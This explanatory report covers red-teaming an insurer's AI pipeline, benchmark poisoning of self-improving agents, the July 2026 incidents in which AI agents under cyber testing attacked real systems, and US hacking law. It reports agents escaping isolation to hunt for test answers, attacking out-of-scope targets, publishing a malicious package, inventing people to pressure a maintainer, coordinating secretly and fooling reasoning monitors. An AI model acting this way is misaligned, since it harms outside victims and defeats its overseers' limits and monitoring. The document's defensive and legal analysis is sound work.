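The team can base two more tests on the RAGFlow attack. Microsoft saw a suspicious outgoing request several days before the attackers ran any code, so the team can imitate that request and see whether anyone investigates. It can also add a marker to the start-up files, which should set off an alarm before the next restart. To check for a weakness like Kestra's, the team tries to list other containers from inside the training job. If it succeeds, the training environment is less isolated than the engineers think.

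Microsoft also recommends giving each team separate keys with spending limits, keeping the providers' own keys in a protected store, and replacing any key an attacker may have seen. The red team can report a dummy key as stolen and time how long staff take to disable it.

A tester who finds a real key by accident reports it without using it, so the staff can replace it. Using the key would mean entering a provider's system, which the insurer has no right to permit.

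### Benchmarks that select or improve models

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends tamper-proof records of how evaluators ran each test and what they found, so that no one can get a bad model approved by falsifying its results. A red team can change a stored score in the replica and check whether the release process detects the change. The team can also alter a test question without touching the scoring software, because a correctly calculated score is just as misleading if the questions are wrong.

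Benchmarks give attackers a more direct way to influence AI agents that rewrite themselves. These agents attempt a benchmark's tasks, look at where they failed, and change their own instructions or tools to do better next time, while the underlying model stays the same. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, September 2026) tested whether an attacker who controlled only the tasks could teach such agents to write insecure code.

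Their main benchmark had five tasks that involved fetching a web page over a secure connection. A program normally checks a site's certificate to confirm that it has connected to the right site. The test servers' certificates would fail this check, so an agent could pass the tasks only by turning the check off. The researchers then gave the resulting agents ten ordinary tasks, three times each, with valid certificates and no reason to skip the check.

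The attack worked on two agents whose self-improvement instructions the researchers had not changed. The Self-Improving Coding Agent wrote insecure code in all 30 attempts after each of three poisoned runs, two with Qwen3.5-397B and one with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hyperagents, using Sonnet 4.5, did the same after both of its poisoned runs. Agents that had improved themselves on a clean version of the benchmark wrote no insecure code. The main limit on this evidence is the small number of runs, since each set of 30 attempts came from a single agent.

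The attack failed on the original version of the third agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its instructions were to look for general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks, and in early experiments it never built the kind of tool the attack needed. Roesner and Kohno then rewrote those instructions to encourage reusable code. With Qwen, the modified agent wrote insecure code in all 30 attempts after both poisoned runs. It wrote no insecure code with Sonnet 4.5 or a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b.

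The original instructions, written to prevent overfitting rather than to improve security, may also have worked as a defence. The experiments don't establish whether they did, because the researchers often changed the model along with the agent. The experiments do show that a model that avoids the insecure habit in one agent may adopt it in another. Sonnet 4.5 avoided it in the modified Darwin Gödel Machine but adopted it in both other agents.

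Removing the poisoned benchmark didn't fix the agents. Roesner and Kohno took one contaminated version of each agent and let it keep improving on different benchmarks. The table shows how many of 30 answers were insecure afterwards.

| Benchmark used next | Modified Darwin Gödel Machine | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| A clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
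| A general security benchmark with a certificate task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks written to penalise this particular flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last benchmark helped much, and a defender could write it only after identifying the poison. Even with that benchmark, just one of the three agents, Hyperagents, deleted the harmful instruction completely.

Automated review was unreliable too. The Self-Improving Coding Agent has three AI reviewers, and in the runs with Qwen all three endorsed turning off the check because it raised the score. The researchers then added a security reviewer and instructed it to veto insecure changes, though nothing in the software enforced a veto. The security reviewer approved the first insecure change, and half of the agent's answers on ordinary tasks were insecure. It objected in the next round, and all the answers after that were safe. An ordinary code scanner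 would have caught this flaw easily, but might miss a subtler one.

A red team that copies this experiment would do better to use a common but harmless coding habit as its marker, such as setting a very long time limit on every request, than a strange phrase. Roesner and Kohno had little success with an unusual backdoor, which the agents tended to treat as specific to one task, while familiar coding habits spread more easily. A strange phrase could therefore make the insurer's agent look safer than it is. The team runs one copy of the agent on the marked tasks and another on clean ones, then compares the code they write for unrelated work.

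Several checks could catch the marker. The benchmark's fingerprint should differ from the publisher's, unless the publisher is the attacker. A reviewer should question the agent's new instruction, and testing the agent on a private set of tasks should reveal the change in its behavior. The result would depend on how much of the benchmark the team altered. Roesner and Kohno used only poisoned tasks, so their work doesn't show whether a few hidden among hundreds of normal ones would have the same effect.

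They also found that Sonnet 4.5 recovered the hidden tests and model answers from old versions of files that Hyperagents had accidentally left within its reach. A red team could test for this kind of leak by leaving a dummy answer file in the same place and watching whether the agent opens it. The altered benchmark itself must stay inside the replica.

### When a supplier refuses a test

The insurer can't run any of these tests inside its data vendor or the company that published its base model without their consent. IOActive's *Preparing for Downstream Attacks on AI Systems* (2025) notes that customers have little or no insight into the AI in the products they buy, and advises them to get as much information from vendors as they can. The insurer can also hold a tabletop exercise to rehearse its response to a supplier's failure.

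In the exercise, the base model's publisher might announce that an intruder had access to its storage for nine days. The insurer's staff then have to work out whether they downloaded the model during that time, which products use it, and who can switch those products off. Whoever runs the exercise should make the staff find the actual records, because they could easily say they would check the model's fingerprint and then discover that nobody saved it.

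An exercise like this takes a few hours and can expose missing records and confusion over who is in charge. But the staff know from the start that there has been an incident, so the exercise can't show whether they would have noticed one. It also can't show whether the supplier's defences would have stopped the intruder.

An attestation is a supplier's formal statement about its own controls. Zeng and colleagues suggest asking model vendors for the declared base model, a list of modifications and evidence of any audits. The insurer could ask its data vendor who can change a letter before delivery, when someone last tried to without permission, and whether an alarm went off. Specific answers with dates are more useful than a general promise to follow good practice, and a refusal to answer is also informative.

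Even an honest attestation may be wrong. If nobody has attacked a control, the vendor may wrongly believe that it works. The attestation may also not cover the labelling firm that the vendor hires. The insurer cannot check most of the answers from outside.

If the vendor agrees to send a fingerprint of each delivery through a separate channel, the red team can alter a delivery after it arrives and see whether the mismatch raises an alarm. Comparing fingerprints would catch tampering on the way to the insurer or in its storage, but not changes by a vendor employee to the letters before the vendor made the fingerprint, which is the attack the insurer was worried about.

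## When tests reach outside systems: the incidents of July 2026

Suppose the travel insurer's red team uses an AI agent to evade the intake checks. The agent can alter letters, submit them and try again much faster than a person. The written scope still puts the data vendor's computers off limits. A human tester who signed it knows that ignoring this limit could mean losing their job or going to court. The agent hasn't signed the scope and learns of the limit only if someone includes it in the instructions, and even then it may not obey. If it disobeys, the vendor's only remaining protection is the network around the replica.

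In July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each discovered that agents they were testing had attacked real systems. These tests measured how well models could hack, which is different from red-teaming a pipeline, but they had a similar setup, with a permitted attacker, an agreed target and a boundary meant to contain both. The agents also reached systems that a pipeline red team would have to leave alone, including a public package registry and a site that hosts models.

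### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an isolated environment, with their usual refusals reduced. The models broke out and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident*, Hugging Face had warned of a breach that exposed internal datasets and user credentials, and people speculated for days about an outside AI agent, before OpenAI identified its own models as the source.

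The models were looking for the answers to their test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models expected to find them in Hugging Face's datasets. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the breach, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The test environment's isolation failed, and monitoring didn't make up for it. OpenAI didn't know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments, and that the agents also got into other third parties' environments. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards on the company's public products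 would have flagged the activity as unsafe, but they weren't applied to this test.

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but only of events from 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis focuses on how the agents worked together through a secret message board. The earlier warning signs probably fall outside that week, so outsiders depend largely on OpenAI's own account of them.

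### Anthropic's models and an open connection

OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents across six runs. All three took place in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a simulated network to retrieve a hidden piece of information. They had internet access, although the prompt said they did not.

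In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, compromised one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

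The prompt said the test environment was isolated, but it had internet access, so no model had to break through a barrier. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither had noticed the open connection. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

OpenAI (2026), another Irregular customer, disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website in an Irregular test, again because the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the problem involved several customers and calls for a discussion of standards for internet access when testing unreleased models.

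Anthropic's first count was also too low. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, its staff discovered a set that the original search had missed, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them more closely and found no further cases of similar severity.

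### UK AISI's tests

UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counts 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the figure for Mythos 5 at nine of 43 runs, which matches UK AISI's totals.

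| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it noted that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being vigilant.

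The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a credential that another company's agent had left exposed. The 43 trials behind Mythos 5's 21% rate therefore weren't independent, and the rate isn't a precise estimate.

UK AISI intended the agents to stay inside the simulated network. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but didn't specify what internet use was allowed. The network connection didn't restrict the agents to the simulated network either. The sandbox that separated them from UK AISI's own systems held, and no agent tried to break out of it. The activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data on 28 July. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour of the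 alert, but by then the agents had been acting outside the simulated network for up to three days.

### Poor test design or misbehaving models

Anthropic's July report called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software and instructions around the model. There was a good case for this, because the prompts gave the models an open-ended instruction to break in, set no limits, and told them they had no internet access. Realistic details are also normal in these exercises, so they don't prove that a target is real.

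Some of the tests were also impossible to complete as intended. In several of UK AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't reach the flag without exceeding its remit. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Better preparation would have prevented both problems. UK AISI also had some warning that agents would look for shortcuts. On 21 July, four days before the unsanctioned activity began, it had reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

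Poor design explains only part of what happened. Some of UK AISI's agents attacked outsiders even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. The five other models completed 44 runs without an unsanctioned action, which suggests that something about Mythos 5 contributed, assuming the faulty prompts were spread fairly evenly among the models. In OpenAI's case, the designers had isolated the models, but the models broke through the isolation.

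In September Anthropic withdrew much of its earlier explanation. It said the models' written reasoning did not justify such strong claims about what they believed. Its researchers had since rerun the models from points in the original transcripts with the evidence changed. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model that had stopped on its own in July continued in most of the reruns, so its earlier restraint may have been luck.

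Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to reasoning biased toward whatever lets the task continue. It still thinks none of them would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

### What happened when the scope was explicit

UK AISI's follow-up experiments are the most useful evidence for anyone writing a scope. Its agents worked for so long that the software periodically replaced their history with a summary, from which they continued. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and inserted up to 16 clarifications indicating in various ways that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model then continued from the edited summary in a simulation with no internet access.

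Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with all 16 clarifications in place, including one stating that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack and to undo what it had already done, it continued the attack in three of the 25.

A direct prohibition therefore worked far better than a description of who was in scope. But three in 25 replays is still 12%, and with so few replays the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. At 12% a run, a test with ten independent runs would have a 72% chance of at least one attack on an outsider. The rate might be lower in fresh runs, because these replays started when an attack was already under way, and the summary still listed the attack among the next steps. The prohibition was also in the summary, whereas an operator would normally put it in the original prompt.

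The replays suggest that asking an agent about the scope first wouldn't show whether it will stay within it. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 was already more likely than not to say, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and harmful, yet it attacked anyway. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm a real person. The size of this gap between what models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap.

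The models' answers about whether the maintainer was real were unreliable. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument in them, all of which favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was staged, although many human developers keep such a file. In both these experiments and Anthropic's PyPI incident, it also cited the year, 2026, as evidence that its surroundings were fake. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish a task, but they have little direct evidence for this. Anthropic's search of its training data found no single cause.

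To see how common the behaviour was, they put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a stated target. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
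| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero for GPT-5.5 isn't reassuring, because the model mostly held back when it saw no workable route. The low figures for newer Anthropic models are hard to interpret because those models often suspected that their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) was being tested, while Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, so it might behave differently on a real network. Results were less encouraging in Anthropic's separate recreation of a challenge with no permitted solution, where Mythos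 5 took severe harmful actions in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%.

Each explanation seems right about a different part of the incidents. The models' behaviour led to the attacks, and open or weak boundaries let them reach real people. An organisation commissioning a red team can do little about a model's training, but it can choose another model, and it controls the test environment.

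### What the organisations changed

UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had made the three changes it had promised and could resume most of its evaluations. It describes these changes as the first phase of the work.

UK AISI set out the changes in August. Internet access used to be the default in its hacking tests, but staff now have to justify it. Detailed network controls, which UK AISI already used in its other evaluations, limit what agents can reach. A new system monitors each run in real time and can block actions as well as report them. Staff also check that the intended route to a solution works.

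When designing how to isolate its tests, UK AISI now assumes that a capable model may try to exceed its remit, and it limits the possible damage in advance. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected".

Anthropic made similar changes. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes a system that blocks a model as soon as it tries to escape or gains internet access and alerts the people in charge. Anthropic also isolated its high-risk internal tests more strongly. OpenAI's plan covers network restrictions, regular automated security tests, better alerts and a central process for handling incidents.

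OpenAI also plans to monitor its models' written reasoning, but Anthropic's experience shows a weakness in this approach. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the July transcripts, the live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Others, which reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards, missed the PyPI attack because they accepted Mythos 5's argument that it was in a simulation. A monitor that watches network connections would avoid this problem because it doesn't assess the agent's reasons for opening them.

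### Scope terms for an automated tester

After the incidents, OpenAI listed the points it would review in its agreements with outside testers, including scope, internet access, lowered safeguards, isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and notification. The incidents suggest terms to write for these points. If the insurer's red team used an agent, the scope could add the following terms to the ordinary rules of engagement.

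| Term | Entry for the insurer | Incident behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | The replica's inbox and intake checks. Everything else is forbidden, even if the agent can reach it | UK AISI's prompt had no rule for using the internet |
| Instructions | The agent's prompt states these limits as prohibitions, and the software repeats them in every summary of its work | Mythos 5 mostly obeyed a prohibition after ignoring a description |
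| Network | No outside connection. Any exception names the address, the purpose and who approved it | UK AISI allowed general access so that agents could fetch tools |
| Proof of isolation | Someone outside the red team tries to connect from the agent's machine before the first run and after every change | Anthropic and Irregular each missed the open connection |
| Names | No fictional company, person or web address that matches a real one | Models attacked real companies with the same names as fictional targets |
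| Way out | A person confirms that the task is possible within the scope, and the agent can end the run by reporting failure | An early Opus 4.6 couldn't abort its task |
| Accounts and people | Dummy credentials only. The agent may not open accounts, publish anything or contact anyone | Mythos 5 published a package and invented people |
| Separate runs | No shared storage, accounts or messages, unless cooperation is part of the test | Agents at OpenAI and UK AISI passed information to one another |
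| Safeguards | A list of every filter switched off and the control that replaces it | All three organisations tested with reduced safeguards |
| Monitoring and halt | Live monitoring of commands and connections, with automatic shutdown at the first attempt to leave the replica | UK AISI's alert came three days after the activity began |
| Notification | A named person tells the owner of any affected outside system within a day | Anthropic identified its incidents on 24 July and notified the owners on 27 July |

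The prohibitions in the prompt are easy to add and worth having, but the terms on network access and automatic shutdown matter more because they don't depend on the agent's cooperation. The red team can test both before the agent starts, using a harmless marker and a stand-in address as in the test of the training job. If the marker gets through, or nothing shuts the replica down, the agent shouldn't run.

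These limits make a test less realistic, which is why UK AISI allowed internet access. The insurer loses little by going offline, since its imagined attacker only alters letters. If the agent needs software, an engineer can copy approved packages into a private store beforehand. A client that wants to know what an agent could do with the whole internet has a harder choice. A simulated internet only partly solves this problem, because models such as GPT-6 Astra often conclude that what they see is fabricated.

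The scope should also say who bears the cost if an agent gets out, although this can't settle criminal liability or bind the outside victim. The insurer will need complete logs to establish what happened. The logs should be kept even when a test appears to have gone well, because Anthropic's fourth incident went unnoticed from January until August.

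## What the law permits

The insurer's scope authorizes its red team to attack only the insurer's own systems. If a test touches a data vendor, a public website or an encyclopedia, the testers need the owner's consent or a good reason to think the law doesn't require it. The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking law, which dates from 1984. It doesn't mention training data or models, so lawyers have had to work out by analogy how it applies to them.

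### Access and damage

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act treats accessing a computer and damaging one as separate offences. A person commits the access offence by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding their authorised access, and thereby obtaining information from it. The computer must be "protected", which in practice includes almost any computer connected to the internet. A first offence carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for financial gain. A hired red team that strays into a third party's system could therefore face the higher limit.

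The U.S. Code defines "damage" to include corrupting data or software as well as making it unavailable. Secretly changing a few training letters would seem to qualify, even if every machine keeps running. The statute has three damage offences.

| What the offender did | State of mind about the damage | Usual maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly sent a program, information, code or command | Intended it, without authorisation | 10 years |
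| Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | Reckless | 5 years |
| Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | None required, but the victim must also suffer a loss | 1 year |

The two longer terms apply only if the offence causes a listed harm, such as $5,000 in losses within a year or damage to ten computers. The offence in the top row matters most for poisoning because someone could commit it without a break-in, by sending harmful data through a channel open to everybody.

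Victims can sue as well. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lists what a plaintiff claiming unauthorised access must show. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorisation or by exceeding it, and obtained information, and someone must have lost at least $5,000 within a year. Loss includes the cost of investigating and repairing the system, so a short investigation by outside specialists could meet that threshold.

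### What Van Buren narrowed

Until 2021, American courts disagreed about what it meant to exceed authorised access. Four federal appeals courts applied the term to people who used legitimate access for an improper purpose, which could include breaching a website's terms of service. Three others did not, and the rest hadn't settled the question. In states under the broader rule, such as Texas and Massachusetts, a customer who tested a model in a way its terms prohibited might have committed a crime.

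*Van Buren v. United States* concerned a police officer who was allowed to search a police database and did so to sell the results. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour by six votes to three. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a person with permission to obtain information doesn't break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. To break it, the person must enter an area of the computer that is off limits to them, such as a file, folder or database. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Ends Long-Running Circuit Split over CFAA “Exceeds Authorized Access” Issue* (2021) describes this as a "gates-up-or-down" approach.

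Suppose the data vendor gives the insurer a login for collecting the insurer's letters. If the red team uses the login to download those letters and plan an attack, its motive doesn't make the download a crime. If the team gets into another customer's folder, it has probably exceeded its authorized access.

The ruling didn't settle what counts as a gate. According to EFF, a digital-rights group, most of the opinion suggests that gates are technical barriers, but a footnote leaves open whether a contract or policy could also count as one. In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, Kilovaty (2024) argues that a model's content restrictions are gates too, so getting past them with a crafted prompt is unauthorised access. He compares it to SQL injection, in which an attacker types commands into a form to make a database reveal restricted records.

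The comparison is weaker than it looks because SQL injection typically retrieves records that the owner has locked away, whereas a jailbroken model usually writes something new. Kilovaty also acknowledges that courts may ask whether a restriction is a real barrier or only a speed bump, which is hard to determine for a language model's refusals. If courts accepted his argument, they might extend it to other filters, including those that developers use to screen training data.

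### Four ways to place altered data

Two papers led by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft apply the CFAA to attacks on machine learning. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018) concludes that poisoning could plausibly violate the CFAA. A prosecutor would argue that the poisoned examples were code and that they damaged the model. This argument is harder to make about a chatbot that learns from what its users type, because it is unclear when ordinary input becomes malicious or when such a model counts as damaged.

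In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) examined eight kinds of attack. They thought poisoning probably amounted to intentional damage, but counted as unauthorised access only in courts that interpreted access broadly. They predicted that the Supreme Court would take the narrower view, and it later did in *Van Buren*, so their warnings about terms of service are largely out of date as a guide to the access offence. Their conclusion about damage still stands, since *Van Buren* concerned a different part of the statute. But they were considering a registered user who corrupts a model through its feedback channel, and most ways of poisoning a training set differ from that.

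The table gives the likely position for four acts when nobody outside the testers' own organisation has consented.

| Act | Access offence | Damage offence |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning one's own replica | No | No |
| Publishing altered data on one's own site | No | Possible, if the publisher means to harm someone's model |
| Editing a public source that others train on | Unlikely while the site lets anyone edit | Possible, for the source as well as the models |
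| Entering a vendor's data store | Yes | Yes, if the testers deliberately alter anything |

Testing on the replica is legally safe because the insurer has authorised both the access and the damage. That authorisation doesn't protect the testers if a test letter gets into the vendor's systems.

Publishing altered data on one's own site is the hardest case. A developer's crawler copies the data from the site, so the publisher never accesses the developer's computer. But the damage offence covers anyone who causes the transmission of "information", and a website transmits its pages to the crawler. The publisher would reply that the developer requested the page and chose to train on it.

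The publisher's intention would probably matter most. Someone who plants a backdoor hoping a competitor's model will learn it is in a much worse legal position than a researcher who posts a harmless marker and announces it. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* finds a similar gap in the law on web pages containing hidden instructions that AI agents read and obey, where there is also no hacker or stolen password. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could buy an expired domain. The site would then belong to the buyer, so the same uncertainty applies. The researchers avoided this uncertainty by never serving altered images.

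After *Van Buren*, a bad motive doesn't make a tester's access to an encyclopedia that anyone may edit unauthorized. That changes if the site's administrators tell the tester to stop. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit held the company Power Ventures liable because it kept causing messages to be sent on Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. False edits may also damage the encyclopedia's data. One edit that a volunteer reverts within minutes is unlikely to cause $5,000 in losses, but thousands of automated edits might.

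Entering the vendor's data store without consent is ordinary hacking, even if the testers have good intentions. Siva Kumar and colleagues concluded the same in 2020 about breaking through a barrier to tamper with a model's supply chain, however a court interpreted the access offence. Their 2018 paper also treats altering a model while a customer downloads it as a straightforward violation.

### Good-faith research and its limits

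Under a Department of Justice policy issued in May 2022, federal prosecutors should decline a *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* case if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research, even if the defendant could be guilty under the statute. Such research means accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the findings mainly to make such systems safer.

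For federal prosecutions, the policy also answers much of what *Van Buren* left open. Prosecutors may not charge someone with exceeding authorised access merely for breaching a public website's terms of service. Such a charge normally requires that the computer's code or settings divide it into separate areas. Prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

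A researcher who finds the vendor's data store open, looks at one file to confirm it and reports the problem would have a fair case for this protection. The case would be weaker if the researcher altered letters to see whether the insurer noticed, because the altered letters could affect real claims. The definition fits web poisoning awkwardly, because it describes a person who accesses a computer, and the publisher of a poisoned page doesn't access one.

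The policy is guidance for prosecutors and gives defendants no rights they can enforce in court. It also doesn't affect civil claims, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out, so a vendor could still sue a researcher the government has decided not to charge. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or foreign governments. Because the definition refers to security flaws, someone who studies bias or harmful answers may fall outside it.

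The Justice Department took its definition from the US Copyright Office, which deals with a different obstacle, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. That section prohibits people from bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, and the Office recommends exemptions every three years. In 2024 the Office considered an exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI, but recommended against it. The Office found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over accounts and platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change.

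That reasoning suggests that much ordinary red-teaming doesn't involve bypassing a lock. An exemption for good-faith security research also remains in force, and it could help a tester who has to bypass a lock on labelling software to look for a security flaw. The insurer doesn't need that exemption to examine its base model, because anyone can open the weights.

### Contracts and safe harbours

Even if a test is legal under these statutes, a contract may forbid it. The data company hiQ won a ruling that collecting public profiles from LinkedIn was not unauthorised access, but it later lost because it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) reports that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

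The insurer has several contracts to check. If it had fine-tuned its model through a commercial provider's service, uploading poisoned letters might breach the provider's terms and lead the provider to close the insurer's account. The licence for the letters might prohibit the insurer from showing them to an outside red team. Siva Kumar and colleagues argued in 2020 that broad terms of service mostly deter honest researchers, who read and worry about them, and don't stop real attackers. Contracts also bind only the people who agree to them, so a company can't use its terms against a stranger who publishes a poisoned web page.

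*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue over good-faith research that followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend the researchers' accounts, since a ban can end a project without any lawsuit. To prevent companies from favouring friendly researchers, the proposal would let independent bodies such as universities help decide who gets access, or give researchers a proper way to appeal.

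One objection is that people who want dangerous material could pretend to be researchers, and a company watching their prompts often couldn't tell the difference. The legal promise is fairly easy to defend, because a company can judge someone's conduct afterwards and withhold protection if they broke the rules. The technical promise is riskier, since it leaves the account open in the meantime. Checking applicants beforehand reduces that risk but brings back some of the gatekeeping the proposal was meant to end.

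Voluntary promises also let the company decide what good faith means and change the terms later. A promise not to sue has no direct effect on a prosecutor. A statement that the research is *authorised* is much stronger, because lack of authorisation is part of the offence.

Some companies have since adopted parts of the idea, including OpenAI in its 2024 rules. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard version. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as a voluntary framework intended to give outside researchers legal clarity, including those who study safety and unexpected behaviour. A company that adopts it treats good-faith AI research as authorised, agrees not to take legal action, and relaxes conflicting terms of service. The protection covers only AI systems that the company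 owns or controls.

A developer owns its training data store and its checkpoints, so a safe harbour of this kind could cover them. But these promises are designed for people who test a finished product from outside, and bug bounty rules commonly exclude the main ways of reaching the data store. A developer's promise also can't cover its data vendor or the volunteers who maintain its libraries. If the insurer wanted outsiders to test its pipeline, it would do better to name the data store and tooling in its promise and give the testers a replica to attack.

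### When an agent leaves its test

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. Its drafters didn't have to consider AI agents attacking outside systems during tests, as happened in July 2026. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, decided that August, the Ninth Circuit held that an AI agent is a tool and can't be the "whoever". Under that ruling, the statute applies only if a person or company accessed the computer.

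The agent in that case shopped on Amazon for users of Perplexity's web browser, although Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products away. The judges decided that the user had accessed Amazon, because the user's browser contacted Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers never did. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September.

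This gives red teams little protection. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the court didn't rule out that a developer could control an agent closely enough to be the one accessing a computer. Ropes & Gray also thinks the result might differ for an agent that contacts other people's servers directly. A red team's agent does this, running on the testers' machines and under the testers' instructions, with no customer in between. A court might therefore easily decide who accessed the outside system, and the dispute would be over whether they did so intentionally.

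Legal experts disagree widely about whether the Hugging Face breach could support criminal charges. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told a Senate hearing that reports on the breach would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute. Johnson (2026), who quotes both in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that nobody at the companies told the agents to attack outsiders, and that a prosecutor has to prove a defendant knew the access was unauthorised when it happened. Ohm's comparison leaves out this problem, because a court can examine an employee's intentions.

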